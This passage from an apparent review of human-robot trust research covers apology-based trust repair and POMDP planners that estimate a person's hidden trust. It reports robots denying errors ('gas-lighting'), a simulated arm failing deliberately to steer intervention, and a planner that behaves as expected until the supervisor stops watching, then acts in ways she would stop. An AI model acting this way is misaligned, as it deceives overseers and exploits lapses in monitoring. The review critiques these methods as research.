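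The warehouse experiment may be consistent with this, even though apologies and denials still helped after the third error among people who believed the robot could feel. The experiment measured the change in trust around each error, so trust could still end well below where it began even if an apology made each drop smaller.

Promises are the riskiest response when the robot may fail again. Tabatabaei and colleagues cite an experiment by Karli and colleagues in which a promise to improve raised trust more than a simple explanation did. They also cite an experiment by Nesset and colleagues in which trust fell further after a robot broke its promise than when it did not respond to its failure.

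Designers should perhaps want the effect of trust repairs to fade. In the simulated warehouse, the robot that promised to get the right box next time got the next two right and then failed again. By the ninth box, participants had good evidence that its promises did not predict lasting improvement, and they were right to give them less weight.

Tabatabaei and colleagues also compared robots that repeated the same failure with robots that failed in different ways. They report in their abstract that repeating the same failure did less damage to trust and perceived intelligence. However, the difference in trust was not significant, and the difference in perceived intelligence was significant only after the second failure. Only 18 people experienced the same failure three times.

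Naderi and colleagues' 2025 experiment with a four-legged robot shows how much trust an expressive apology might restore. The robot fetched foam bricks for a wall in one task and counted the bricks left in storage in the other. Its screen showed a glad face after a success and a sad face after a failure, when the robot also apologised aloud and asked for a second chance. The 30 participants' trust averaged 65.3 out of 100 before they began.

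| Task | After success | After failure | After apology | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetching bricks | 76.5 | 57.0 | 65.6 | 44% |
| Counting bricks | 74.2 | 54.1 | 61.8 | 38% |

Participants gave the last rating before the robot had attempted anything else, so they had no new evidence that it had become more competent. In the fetching task, their ratings of its competence and consistency still rose from the low 50s to the low 60s. The share willing to give it another task, however, fell from 90% after one failure to 63% after two.

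The experiment had no group that saw the failure without the apology, so some of the recovery might have happened anyway. Trust fell further after the first apology among the five participants with the most negative attitudes to robots. Several of them said that on a noisy building site, an apology is less useful than immediate action. Five people are too few to establish a pattern, but the complaint is reasonable.

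### Warning before the error

Kox, Siegling and Kerstholt (2022), in *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams*, tested apologies and advance warnings in the same experiment. They showed 64 civilians and 65 soldiers first-person videos of two house searches in which a small drone advised on danger. In each house, the drone wrongly reported that the second floor was clear, and the viewer then came across a thief or a smoking bomb. In one of the houses, the drone stated how certain it was of each piece of advice, and it gave 70% for the wrong report. Half the participants later heard it attribute the error to a faulty camera or sensor signal and apologise for putting them in danger.

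Among civilians, average trust on a six-point scale fell from 4.45 to 2.73 after the error. It then rose by 0.34 points without the apology and by 0.80 with it, so the apology roughly doubled the recovery. As in Naderi and colleagues' experiment, the apology raised trust without new evidence, because participants rated their trust before they learned whether the drone's next advice was right.

The apology had no significant effect on soldiers. A few told Kox and colleagues that soldiers often admit a mistake with "I was wrong" but rarely say "I am sorry", which may explain the result. However, the researchers analysed the two groups separately, and a significant effect in only one does not show that the groups differ.

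The certainty figures did not lower civilians' trust before the error, and after it their trust was 0.43 points higher than when the drone gave no figures. Among soldiers, the figures did not significantly reduce the loss of trust. The civilians' smaller loss could reflect good calibration. Someone who hears that a report is 70% certain should expect about three such reports in ten to be wrong, so one error is only weak evidence against the drone. But the researchers had scripted the figures, and a drone that attached "70%" to every report might lose just as little trust without helping anyone tell correct reports from wrong ones.

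De Visser and colleagues use signal detection theory to connect warnings with repairs in their theory of long-term trust in human-robot teams. A robot predicts whether it is about to fall short of its partner's expectations, and the right response depends on whether the prediction is correct.

| | The robot falls short | The robot does not fall short |
|---|---|---|
| It predicted a problem | It warns its partner beforehand and can refer back to the warning | The warning was unnecessary and may lower trust unfairly |
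| It predicted no problem | It needs to repair trust afterwards | It needs no special response |

According to the theory, trust should also be dampened after a lucky success or an error that nobody has noticed. Suppose the drone finds a crack that it must have missed on its previous flight. Its software could report the miss to the inspector, who would not otherwise have discovered it. Her trust would fall, as it should, but a maker who wants satisfied customers has little incentive to include such a message.

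### Goodwill as a running balance

In de Visser and colleagues' model, trust calibration can be passive or active. In passive calibration, team members predict how trustworthy a partner will be and correct their predictions when the partner does better or worse than expected. In active calibration, one team member infers that another has the wrong idea of what the first can do, and deliberately tries to correct that idea. For example, the drone's software might infer that the inspector expects too much of the drone in fog and warn her.

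Both processes add to or draw on what the model calls relationship equity, the accumulated goodwill between two partners. Helpful or friendly acts increase it, and failures reduce it. The idea comes partly from John Gottman's research on couples, which tracked the running total of positive minus negative behaviour during conversations. A robot that has built up a lot of goodwill should lose little trust after a mistake, while even a small mistake could badly damage a relationship that is already poor.

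The paper is not quite consistent about how to calculate equity. It defines equity as the accumulated difference between good and bad acts, but recommends measuring it as the area under a graph of the running total. Suppose one robot helps its partner twice and then lets her down twice, while another does the reverse. If each act counts for one point, both finish with a balance of zero. The running totals are 1, 2, 1, 0 for the first robot and −1, −2, −1, 0 for the second, so the areas are about 4 and −4. By the area measure, the first robot has far more goodwill, although it has just let its partner down twice.

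De Visser and colleagues set out ten propositions. The first five concern relationship equity. For example, teams with little of it should rely more on formal agreements about who does what, and teams with plenty should work more informally. The sixth is that a robot will cause less miscalibration if it correctly anticipates when it will violate trust. In the last four, they predict that well-timed and proportionate repair raises trust, that dampening makes trust more resilient, and that transparency and explanations each help calibrate trust.

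Researchers have tested parts of the last four propositions. Several experiments show that repair can raise trust, and *When Robots Say No* cites one in which the timing of a repair affected how many people followed a robot in a simulated evacuation. The results for civilians in Kox and colleagues' experiment partly support the proposition on dampening, and tests of transparency and explanations have had mixed results. None of the repair experiments by Kox, Naderi or Esterwood and their colleagues measured relationship equity. They were too short to build much of it, since even Naderi and colleagues' sessions lasted at most two hours.

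To test whether relationship equity reduces the loss of trust after an error, researchers would have to separate the effect of goodwill from that of a good performance record. Guo and Yang's Beta model also predicts that trust will fall less after a failure if the robot has a long good record, because each new result matters less as experience accumulates. But relationship equity could also come from jokes and small talk. If it protects trust in the same way, a friendly drone could miss more cracks than an unfriendly one before the inspector stopped trusting it.

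### Expressive robots

Errors may also do more damage when a robot is friendly. In *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior*, Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues (2026) studied face-to-face conversations with Pepper, a humanoid robot. According to Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes*, 50 men each had three interactions with Pepper in one session, in which they chatted, chose survival items for a desert island and ranked paintings. The robot gestured, nodded and made eye contact with half of the men, and used the same words but stayed motionless with the rest. A hidden operator controlled it in both cases.

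The robot behaved well in the first two interactions. In the third, it interrupted, made irrelevant remarks and defended its choices with bad reasoning. Trust ratings fell sharply for both versions of the robot, and its influence on participants' decisions fell by more than half. When the expressive version made errors, activity rose in brain regions that people use to reason about other minds. Levels of the hormone oxytocin rose as trust fell. The researchers interpret this as vigilance towards a partner who has broken a social rule.

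Krueger concludes that people penalize a charming robot more for its mistakes, but the evidence for this is less direct than the evidence that errors reduce trust. Exploratory analyses of a small group linked brain activity to oxytocin, then to trust, then to behaviour, but only with the expressive robot. The main experiment always put the errors last, although a further analysis with a different order found small effects in the same direction. The errors were mostly bad manners and bad arguments, so the results may not apply to errors such as a drone missing a crack.

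These findings complicate the advice that follows from the warehouse experiment, because a robot that seems to have feelings may apologise more effectively but may also lose more influence when it errs. Topoglu and colleagues did not test whether an apology would have restored the expressive robot's influence.

### Enough trust for the task

Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, argue that teams should aim for sufficient trust, an approach they call "trust satisficing", instead of concentrating on repair. The trust a task requires can change even when nobody has made a mistake. For example, a team may trust a slow rover enough to let it map an empty building alone, but not trust a drone enough to let it fly near civilians.

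If trust is too low for the task, the robot can try to raise it, or the team can give a person more control so that the task requires less trust. If the robot's abilities no longer suit the task, the robot should lower trust. Before a mission, the team would agree on the conditions for changing the robot's autonomy and who is responsible for its actions.

During the mission, software would estimate trust from behaviour such as delegation and manual overrides, because questionnaires would be disruptive. Webb and Hunt also suggest estimating it from how closely people and robots coordinate their movements. In their earlier experiment, 22 people each searched a large room with two robots. The degree to which participants moved in sync with the robot they used most correlated with changes in their trust.

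Reducing autonomy has the advantage that nobody has to change how much they trust the robot. If the inspector does not trust the drone to assess a foggy span, she can steer it herself and examine the photographs. This helps only if she does the job better than the drone. A team may also have sufficient but undeserved trust in a robot, and send it into a building that it cannot search properly. The proposal therefore still depends on a good estimate of what the robot can do. Webb and Hunt present it as a framework, without an experiment comparing teams that use it with teams that don't.

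### What would make a repair honest

An apology can restore trust without making the machine any less likely to fail, a danger Esterwood and Robert acknowledge. Kox's and Naderi's experiments show that trust can recover before people see any improvement. People may even prefer a machine that performs worse. Robohub describes an experiment in which most users preferred an expressive, apologetic version of the humanoid robot BERT2 to a more efficient version that made fewer errors, even though the expressive one took 50% longer.

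Repairing trust after an error helps when trust has fallen below the system's actual reliability. The drone finds 60 of every 100 cracks in fog. If a miss leads the inspector to expect only 30, a message that brings her back to 60 improves her calibration. If she expected 90 before the miss and now expects 60, her trust is correct, and an apology that restores it to 90 does harm. A system that apologises after every error to regain trust can therefore raise it too high.

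An honest repair must also be true. The warehouse robot picked the wrong box and then denied it. De Visser and colleagues include "gas-lighting" in their list of repair methods and define it as stating that no error occurred. Such responses might restore trust, but only by misinforming the user.

Apologies raise another problem if they work by making people think a robot has feelings. Esterwood and Robert suggest that designers could encourage this belief, for example with a friendly style, but note that critics consider doing so deceptive. The soldiers' "I was wrong" admits the error without expressing regret, which the machine may be unable to feel.

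A robot can also report what has changed since the error. In *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025), one robot blames a smudged camera for a wrong delivery and adds, "A staff member has cleaned the lens, so this won't happen again." That report is a good reason to trust the robot more if the smudge caused the error and somebody did clean the lens, but even then, "this won't happen again" is too strong a claim. The inspector would learn more from a test in which the cleaned camera found 45 of 50 known cracks.

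If nobody has fixed the fault that caused an error, the robot should tell its user when to expect the error again. For example, a drone could report that it missed a crack because of fog, and that it misses about 40 cracks in 100 in fog but 10 in 100 in clear weather. That message could both lower the user's trust in the drone for foggy flights (dampening) and restore it for clear ones (repair).

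Researchers could test trust repairs as they would other trust cues. They could have a robot that engineers have fixed and one that they haven't each report its own test results, then check whether trust rises more in the fixed robot. In the experiments by Esterwood and Robert, by Kox, and by Naderi, the robot's later performance did not depend on whether it had apologised, so higher trust alone could not show that a repair had improved calibration.

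## Planning when the human's trust is hidden from the robot

A robot can change a person's trust with words, such as a warning or an apology, and also through the order in which it does its tasks. For example, it can start with jobs that people will let it finish. To choose a good order, its software has to estimate the human's trust, predict how each action will change it, and compare plans whose benefits may appear only several steps later. Most researchers who build such planners use a mathematical model called a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP.

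### States, actions, rewards and beliefs

A POMDP extends a simpler model, the Markov decision process (MDP), which describes a task as a series of steps. At each step, the world is in some state and the robot chooses an action. The state then changes, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action, and the robot receives a reward, a number that rates the result. For the bridge inspector's drone, the state might be its battery level and the spans it has yet to inspect. At each step, it could inspect a particular span or fly back to charge. It would earn points for each span it inspected and lose many if it ran out of power in the air.

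A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. The best policy earns the highest expected total reward over the whole task, so it may send the drone back to charge, which earns nothing itself but lets the drone reach the far spans. Planners usually discount later rewards a little. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a reward ten steps away counts for about 90% of its value.

An MDP assumes that the robot knows the state. The drone can read its battery level but not the inspector's trust. In a POMDP, part of the state is hidden, and the robot receives observations that depend on it, such as whether the inspector takes over the controls. The robot maintains a belief, which is a probability for each possible value of the hidden part, and updates it after each observation, much as OPTIMo does. A POMDP policy gives an action for every belief.

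Suppose the drone can next inspect either an ordinary span, worth 4 points, or a difficult one beneath the deck, close to power cables. The difficult span earns 10 points if the inspector lets the drone fly it and loses 2 if she takes over. She lets the drone continue 90% of the time when her trust is high and 20% when it is low. If the probability that her trust is high is 0.7, according to the software, the chance that she lets the drone continue is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. The difficult span is then worth 0.69 × 10 − 0.31 × 2 = 6.28 points on average, more than the ordinary span. If the probability is only 0.3, the difficult span is worth 2.92 points on average, and the drone should inspect the ordinary one.

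Looking further ahead can change the choice. Flying an ordinary span well may raise her trust, and her reaction to the difficult one would reveal how much she trusts the drone. A POMDP planner accounts for both effects because both affect later rewards. Because a belief can take infinitely many values, computing an exact solution is too slow for all but small problems, so most planners approximate.

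### A robot that clears a table

Chen and colleagues call their version the trust-POMDP. In their task, a robot arm and a person clear three sealed water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. The robot reaches for one object at a time, and the person either lets it continue or steps in and moves the object. The team's reward depends on the object and the outcome.

| Outcome | Bottle | Fish can | Wine glass |
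|---|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Robot fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| Person intervenes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

To plan, the robot has to predict when the person will intervene, which could depend on everything that has happened so far. Even with five objects, there are 20 different orders and 32 patterns of intervention, or 640 possible histories. Chen and colleagues simplify the problem mainly by using trust in place of the history. Their model assumes that two people with the same trust are equally likely to intervene when they face the same table and the same robot action, whatever each has seen before. With seven levels of trust and 16 combinations of remaining objects, the model has only 112 states.

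The first part of the model describes how trust changes with the robot's performance:

θ(t + 1) ~ N(αₑ θ(t) + βₑ, σₑ)

Here θ(t) is trust at step t, N(m, s) is a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation s, and e is the event that just happened, such as "the robot succeeded with the glass" or "the person intervened at the can". Each event has its own α, β and σ. If a failure had the invented values α = 0.6 and β = 0.8, trust would fall on average from 6 to 4.4, but only from 3 to 2.6.

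The second part connects trust with intervention. It first turns trust into b, the person's belief that the robot will succeed with object j, and then turns b into the probability that the person lets the robot continue:

b = S(γⱼ θ + ηⱼ)

P(let the robot continue) = S(b × reward for success + (1 − b) × reward for failure)

The function S(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), where e ≈ 2.718, is an S-shaped curve that converts any number into a probability. Because γⱼ and ηⱼ differ between objects, a person with a given level of trust can be confident in the robot with bottles but doubtful with glasses.

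If a person believes the robot will succeed with the wine glass 90% of the time, the expected reward is 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 9 = 1.8, and the probability is S(1.8) = 0.86. At 75%, the expected reward is 0 and the probability is 0.50. The table also includes the other two objects.

| Believed chance of success | Bottle | Fish can | Wine glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| 75% | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
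| 70% | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.35 |

If the person's confidence in the robot drops from 90% to 70%, the chance that they let it take a bottle hardly changes, but the chance that they let it take the glass falls by more than half. The robot can therefore attempt bottles while trust is low, and it benefits most from higher trust when it reaches for the glass.

Under the formula, even a person who is certain the robot will succeed with a bottle lets it continue only 73% of the time, because S(1) is 0.73. But in the later experiments, participants let the robot try the bottles even when their trust was low.

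### How much trust adds to the model

Chen and colleagues estimated the parameters of these equations using valid data from 222 of the 231 participants in an online experiment. Participants watched videos of the robot reaching for each object, decided whether to intervene, saw the result and answered Muir's four questions about trust. In one session the robot always succeeded, and in another it often failed. Trust rose after successes and stayed level or dipped slightly after interventions. It fell after failures, and fell further when it had been higher beforehand.

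They also fitted a model without trust, in which a person's belief about each object never changes. The log-likelihood, which is the log of the probability of people's actual choices under a model, was −153.37 with trust and −156.40 without it. The difference of 3.03 means that those choices were about 21 times as probable under the model with trust.

That is a small gain for a more flexible model. The version with trust has at least three more adjustable numbers, since it uses two for each type of object instead of one, and extra numbers improve the fit even when they only capture noise. Under the Akaike information criterion, a common standard for comparing models, three extra numbers are worth including only if they raise the log-likelihood by more than 3. The gain here is only slightly above 3. Chen and colleagues attribute the poor fit of both models to large differences between people.

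### Bottles first, glass last

The better evidence comes from experiments in which people worked with the planner. Chen and colleagues compared the trust-POMDP robot with a "myopic" robot that used the model without trust. The myopic robot took the glass first, then the can, then the bottles, while the trust-POMDP robot started with the bottles and left the glass until last. Both robots succeeded every time. The online experiment had 101 participants with the trust-POMDP robot and 100 with the myopic one, and the laboratory experiment with a real arm had ten with each.

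| Experiment | Reduction in interventions at the can | Reduction in interventions at the glass |
|---|---|---|
| Online (201 people) | 54% | 31% |
| Real robot (20 people) | 100% | 71% |

Teams with the trust-POMDP robot earned significantly more points in both experiments. The robots never failed, so every intervention lost the team a guaranteed success.

Average trust, however, did not differ significantly between the two robots. Chen and colleagues point out that a success with the glass or the can raised trust more when it came early. People resisted the myopic robot more, but when they let it take the glass, its success raised their trust more. The trust-POMDP robot had an advantage because it reached for the glass after people had watched it handle easier objects.

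A simpler robot that always took the least fragile object first might have done as well without estimating anyone's trust, but neither experiment tested one. The myopic robot was also a weak baseline. If trust never changes, the order of the objects barely matters, so the slight discount on later rewards is enough to send the robot to the glass first.

### Dropping bottles on purpose

Chen and colleagues then used their model to simulate a robot that drops the wine glass 90% of the time. Letting this robot try is worth 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9 = −7.8 points on average, so the person should always intervene. The planner's first solution was to have the robot reach for the glass at the start, when the person was most likely to intervene.

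They next let the robot fail deliberately with any object, and cut the reward for a bottle from 1 to 0.3. The planner now began with the fish can to test the person's trust. If the person intervened, the robot inferred that trust was already low and had no need to lower it before trying the glass. If the person let it continue, the robot inferred that trust was high and dropped the bottles on purpose to lower it, so the person was likely to intervene when it then reached for the glass.

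The reduced reward for bottles makes the sacrifice much easier to justify. Three bottles are now worth at most 0.9 points, so sacrificing them is worthwhile if it makes the person about 12 percentage points more likely to rescue the glass. At the original reward of 1 point per bottle, the robot could lose 3 points, and the chance of a rescue might have to rise by 38 percentage points to make up for the loss.

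For comparison, Chen and colleagues computed a policy that maximises trust instead of reward. It starts with the glass, partly because people are most likely to intervene at the start and partly because a failure does less damage before trust has grown. Over 10,000 simulated runs each, the mean reward was −1.36 for the policy that maximised performance and −1.65 for the one that maximised trust. The difference is statistically significant, but with 20,000 runs even a very small difference would be. The test statistic implies that this one is about 6% of the standard deviation between runs. The simulation shows that maximising trust need not maximise performance, though the loss in this case was small.

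Chen and colleagues did not test the policy of deliberate failure with human subjects, though readers could easily assume they did because the abstract mentions it alongside the experiments with participants. Real people might react differently from simulated ones. Someone who saw the robot place a can on the tray and then drop three bottles in a row might conclude that it had broken down, or guess that it was dropping them on purpose.

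Chen and colleagues had their robot arm fail on purpose because it could not speak. A robot with a screen could instead display a warning that it drops nine out of ten glasses.

### Asking for help with the hard ones

Another way to avoid an unwelcome attempt is to ask for help. Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava (2024), in *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, had people supervise a simulated robot that collected objects from grocery shelves. The robot could try to pick up each object itself or ask the supervisor to steer the arm with a joystick. When it tried by itself, it succeeded with 97% of the easy objects and 75% of the objects behind obstacles. The team earned 3 points when the robot succeeded, 1 when it asked for help and none when the supervisor interrupted an attempt, and it lost 4 points when the robot failed.

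The researchers used the behaviour of 33 students to estimate a model with two levels of trust. Supervisors let the robot try hard objects 94% of the time when their trust was high and 43% when it was low. A success with a hard object turned low trust into high trust 64% of the time, but a success with an easy object never did. This result is hard to reconcile with the table-clearing robot's strategy of building trust with bottles. Perhaps easy successes can strengthen moderate trust but not repair trust that a failure has damaged.

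Under the planner's policy, the robot never asked for help with easy objects, and asked for help with hard ones unless the probability of high trust exceeded about 0.73. The immediate rewards alone give almost the same threshold. An attempt that the supervisor allows is worth 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 1.25 points and asking is worth 1, so the robot should try if the supervisor will allow it at least 80% of the time. With the percentages above, that happens when the probability of high trust is about 0.73. The future benefits of trust therefore seem to have hardly affected the policy, although Mangalindan and colleagues describe the robot as building trust when it asks. The estimated chance that a request for help would restore low trust was 13%, with a standard error of 17 percentage points, so it could well be zero.

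In a second experiment, 18 people provided usable data after working with both this robot and one that didn't account for trust and never asked for help. The median score was 84 with the first robot and 69 with the second. Participants also reported more trust after working with the first robot (50.7 versus 44.9 on Schaefer's 14-item scale). People may like a robot that can identify which jobs are hard for it, in which case their higher trust would have a reasonable basis.

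Good luck probably enlarged the gap in scores. Each session had 20 easy and 20 hard objects, so if the robot was as reliable as before, even a supervisor who never interrupted could expect only about 81 points. The robot that ignored trust also chose never to ask for help by a very small margin, since it valued a hard attempt at 1.02 points and a request for help at 1.

*Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (2024) describes a related planner that also estimates how engaged the supervisor is in a second task, tracking a moving target. The median score was 65.75, compared with 57 for a robot that never asked for help, and interruptions fell from 23 to 16. Including engagement makes sense because a supervisor who is busy elsewhere may leave the robot alone without trusting it.

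### Choosing how much to show

A planner can also vary the information on the display without changing the robot's work. Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020), in *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, tried this in a simulated search of buildings, half of which hid gunmen. A robot scouted each building and recommended light or heavy armour. A search took 3 seconds in light armour and 7 in heavy, but meeting gunmen in light armour added 20 seconds. The robot was right 70% of the time. It could show its recommendation alone, with a bar indicating the level of danger it had sensed, or with both the bar and seven thermal images of the interior. More information helps people catch a wrong recommendation, but takes time to read.

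The model has two hidden states, trust and workload, each either high or low. The software infers trust from whether a person follows the recommendation, and workload from how long the person takes to respond. In data from 196 people, those in the "high trust" state followed the recommendation 98% of the time, and those in the "low trust" state rejected it more than 99% of the time. The trust state is therefore almost the same as reliance. A person who generally trusts the robot but overrules it after seeing a gunman in one of the images would count as distrustful.

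The reward weighs correct decisions against speed. With equal weights, the planner never showed the images. With 91% or 95% of the weight on correct decisions, it showed them when trust was very likely to be high, because someone with high trust might otherwise accept a wrong recommendation.

Akash and colleagues tested the planner in two further experiments, with usable data from 100 and 97 people. Its results on both decisions and response times fell between those of a robot that always showed the images and one that never showed more than its recommendation. Designers can use the weight to choose a compromise, but the planner did not outperform the better fixed display on either measure. The experiments did not include a robot that alternated between displays at random, which might also have produced intermediate results.

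The images were so useful partly because the robot's recommendation alone was not reliable enough to justify light armour. When the robot recommends light armour, there is still a 30% chance of gunmen, so following the advice takes 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 23 = 9 seconds on average, compared with 7 seconds in heavy armour. Participants did not know the robot's error rate, but someone who did, and who saw only the recommendation, should have worn heavy armour every time.

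To keep the calculation manageable, the planner also assumes that it will know the person's true state after the next step. But this removes any reason to choose an action in order to learn about trust, the way the table-clearing robot did with the fish can.

### Choosing a message

In *Simulation Evidence of Trust Calibration* (Herse, Vitale and Williams, 2023), a planner chooses between a disclaimer, a request for more information and no message. The simulation is based on an earlier experiment in which 118 people received advice that was right 60% of the time as they judged whether X-rays showed pneumonia.

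Their planner infers trust from a measure in signal detection theory called response bias:

c = −[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)] / 2

A negative c means that a person tends to accept advice, and a positive c means that they are reluctant to. The eager inspector, who relied on the drone in 80% of the cases where it was right and 50% of those where it was wrong, has a c of −0.42. The wary inspector, who relied on it in 50% and 20% of those cases, has a c of +0.42. They have the same sensitivity and differ only in their willingness to rely on the drone, which c measures. The software can't estimate c from one decision, so it needs a batch of cases with known answers.

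Simulated people made 63% of their decisions correctly when the planner chose the messages, 58% with no messages and 55% with random messages, so poorly chosen messages could be worse than none. The planner's advantage may not carry over to real users, because each simulated person responded to a given message the same way throughout. The planner only had to learn which message suited each person, without tracking changes in trust. It also had 1,000 cases with known answers for each person, far more than most users would provide.

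The messages contained no evidence about the advice. In the original experiment, the disclaimer warned that qualities of the X-ray might affect the system, but it appeared regardless of what the X-ray looked like. When the system asked for more information, people's answers had no effect on its recommendation. A planner that chose among warnings that were true and specific would be more useful, but the planning problem would be harder because the right warning would depend on the case as well as the user.

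### Trust as a requirement on the route

In all these planners, trust matters only because it affects the reward. *Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications* (Yu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) makes trust part of the task. Temporal logic is a formal language for requirements about order and time, with operators such as "eventually" and "until". The version used in the paper can also refer to the robot's beliefs. In one example, an automated car has to visit three junctions in a given order, the driver's trust must never fall to the lowest of seven levels, and on arrival the probability that trust is 6 or 7 must be at least one half.

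The software turns the requirements into a checklist of which parts the car has completed and adds it to the state of the POMDP. It then searches for the policy most likely to meet all the requirements. The choice of roads affects trust because each road has its own incidents, such as a pedestrian crossing or an oncoming truck, and drivers watch how the car handles them. However, the requirement on low trust barely constrains the car, because under the formula the car breaks it only if the software assigns probability 1 to the lowest trust level.

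Twenty-one people rode in a driving simulator, where they could take over at any incident and reported their trust using buttons on the steering wheel. The car met the requirements on 85% of the trust-aware routes and 77.5% of the shortest routes. Average trust was 4.60 on the trust-aware routes and 4.39 on the shortest. Yu and colleagues report no significance test. With about 40 drives of each kind, the difference in success is roughly three drives, which could easily be due to chance.

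Participants also said afterwards that they might have trusted the car more if it had braked earlier for pedestrians. Changing how the car brakes might raise trust more than a detour would. It could also make the car safer, while a detour chosen to impress the driver doesn't improve the car's abilities.

### Cars that keep drivers guessing

A robot and a human may also have different goals. *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues, 2026) studies an automated car that repeatedly tries to merge in front of the same driver. If she learns that it always gives way, she may stop letting it in. The hidden state is how much she expects the car to yield, which is closer to a prediction of its behavior than to trust as this field uses the term.

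In "trust" mode, the car moves predictably and signals that it will accommodate the driver. In "influence" mode, it chooses movements that keep the driver unsure of what it will do. An adaptive version switches to influence mode when fewer than 60% of its last five merges have succeeded or when the driver seems confident that the car will yield. In all three, the planner rejects movements with too high a risk of a collision or a failed merge.

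Thirty people drove through 20 merges with each version in a simulator. Median trust on a seven-point scale was 5 in trust mode, 3 for the adaptive version and 2 in influence mode. The adaptive version was about as good as influence mode at getting drivers to yield. Mun and colleagues emphasise that it preserved more trust than influence mode, but its median was still two points below trust mode, and participants found it harder to anticipate. The lower trust may have been well calibrated, since the car got drivers to yield by being hard to predict.

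Mun and colleagues also conclude that drivers yield because the car is unpredictable, not because it is assertive. They support this with a simulation in which an assertive but predictable car did no better than the accommodating one. But they had programmed the simulated drivers to become cautious when unsure and aggressive when sure, so the result was largely built in. They later ran the adaptive version on a real vehicle, and it merged in front of a human driver ten times in a row.

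### One model for many people

Most of these planners learn a single model from many people and apply it to everyone, so they can mistake an intervention caused by a person's self-confidence for a sign of low trust. *A Computational Model of Coupled Human Trust and Self-confidence Dynamics* (Williams, Yuh and Jain, 2023) therefore treats trust and self-confidence as two hidden states, using data from 340 participants. It leaves policy design to future work.

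Other researchers have also developed a way to estimate trust before building a planner that uses the estimate. *Estimating Trust in Human-Robot Collaboration through Behavioral Indicators and Explainability* (2026) describes software that predicts from a person's body language how they would like a nearby robot to move. A robot could use the prediction to adjust its speed and its distance from the person, but the researchers have not yet tested the software with a robot that adapts to its predictions.

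People also differ in how their trust responds to the same events. In *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (2025), a study of 51 supervisors, 59.2% had what the researchers call ambivalent trust dynamics, 32.6% pessimistic and 8.2% optimistic. The researchers fitted both a general model and a separate model for each group, so that a robot could start with the general one and switch to a better-fitting one as it observes its user. These differences matter for a robot that deliberately drops bottles, because the number of failures that makes an average user watchful could lead a pessimistic one to stop the robot from touching anything else on the table.

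## Planning for a supervisor who may or may not watch

The robots that clear tables and collect groceries work with a partner who sees everything they do, but a supervisor with other work has to decide whether to watch at all. *Trust-Aware Planning*, which Zahra Zahedi, Mudit Verma, Sarath Sreedharan and Subbarao Kambhampati presented at a robotics conference in 2023, describes a planner for this situation. The robot does its early jobs the way the supervisor expects, even when that takes longer. Once she trusts it enough to watch less, it switches to faster methods that would have surprised her.

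### Two maps of the same bridge

Suppose the drone has to fly from one span to the next. On the inspector's map, flying under the deck takes 4 minutes and flying over it takes 6. But the drone has detected scaffolding under the deck, and flying slowly through it would take 10 minutes.

In the framework, the robot has a model of the task, which lists the possible actions, their costs, the starting point and the goal. It also has a copy of the supervisor's model, which may differ in any of these. An explicable plan is one that matches what she expects the robot to do. Its explicability score is

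EX(π) = −δ(π_E, π)

where π is the robot's plan, π_E is the plan she expects, and δ is the distance between them. A common choice for δ is how much more the robot's plan costs than the expected one, according to her model. Flying over the deck costs 2 minutes more on her map, so it scores −2. Flying under it scores 0, the highest possible score.

The robot can also correct her model. If the drone reports the scaffolding, the route over the deck becomes the shortest on her map too, and its score rises to 0. A minimally complete explanation includes only what she needs to see that the plan is best, so it would mention the scaffolding but not the state of the battery. Explaining also takes time, in this case one minute of reading.

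| Strategy | Cost | Explicability score |
|---|---|---|
| Fly under the deck, as she expects | 10 minutes | 0 |
| Explain, then fly over the deck | 7 minutes | 0 |
| Fly over the deck without explaining | 6 minutes | −2 |

The framework also allows a compromise, such as a partial explanation, but the researchers tested only the two extremes, a perfectly explicable plan and the robot's optimal plan.

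### Trust levels as states

A higher-level MDP chooses a strategy for each job. Its states are levels of trust, and the robot learns the current level by asking the supervisor. Each level has its own task, so she can give the robot different work as her trust grows.

A perfectly explicable plan always raises trust by one level, unless it is already at the top. For any other plan, the result depends on ω, the probability that she watches, and p, the probability that her trust survives what she sees:

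- Trust rises with probability 1 − ω, because she did not watch and finds the job done.
- It stays the same with probability ω × p.
- It falls with probability ω × (1 − p).

The expected cost of a job is

(1 − ω) × cost of the full plan + ω × cost when she watches

If she watches a surprising plan, she is likely to stop it. The second cost then includes the work done so far and a penalty for not reaching the goal.

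In their demonstration, the researchers gave the four levels trust values of 0, 0.26, 0.51 and 0.76, and set ω to one minus trust. They set p to 0 for the lowest-cost plan, so it is fully surprising and always lowers trust if she sees it. The table applies these values to the drone, assuming for now that it cannot send messages and that a flight she stops counts as 13 minutes.

| Trust | She watches | Surprising plan raises trust | Surprising plan lowers trust | Expected cost of surprising plan |
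|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | Already lowest | 13.00 |
| 0.26 | 74% | 26% | 74% | 11.18 |
| 0.51 | 49% | 51% | 49% | 9.43 |
| 0.76 | 24% | Already highest | 24% | 7.68 |

The expected route takes 10 minutes at every trust level. At the third level, a planner that considered only the current job would therefore choose the surprising route and save 0.57 minutes. But if the drone first does what the supervisor expects, it reaches the top level and can take the surprising route on the next job, for a total of 10 + 7.68 = 17.68 minutes. If it surprises her on the first job, it has a 49% chance of falling to the second level, where the best choice takes 10 minutes. The two jobs then take 9.43 + 0.51 × 7.68 + 0.49 × 10 = 18.25 minutes on average. A planner that considers both jobs therefore builds trust first, so that it can save more time with the surprising route later.

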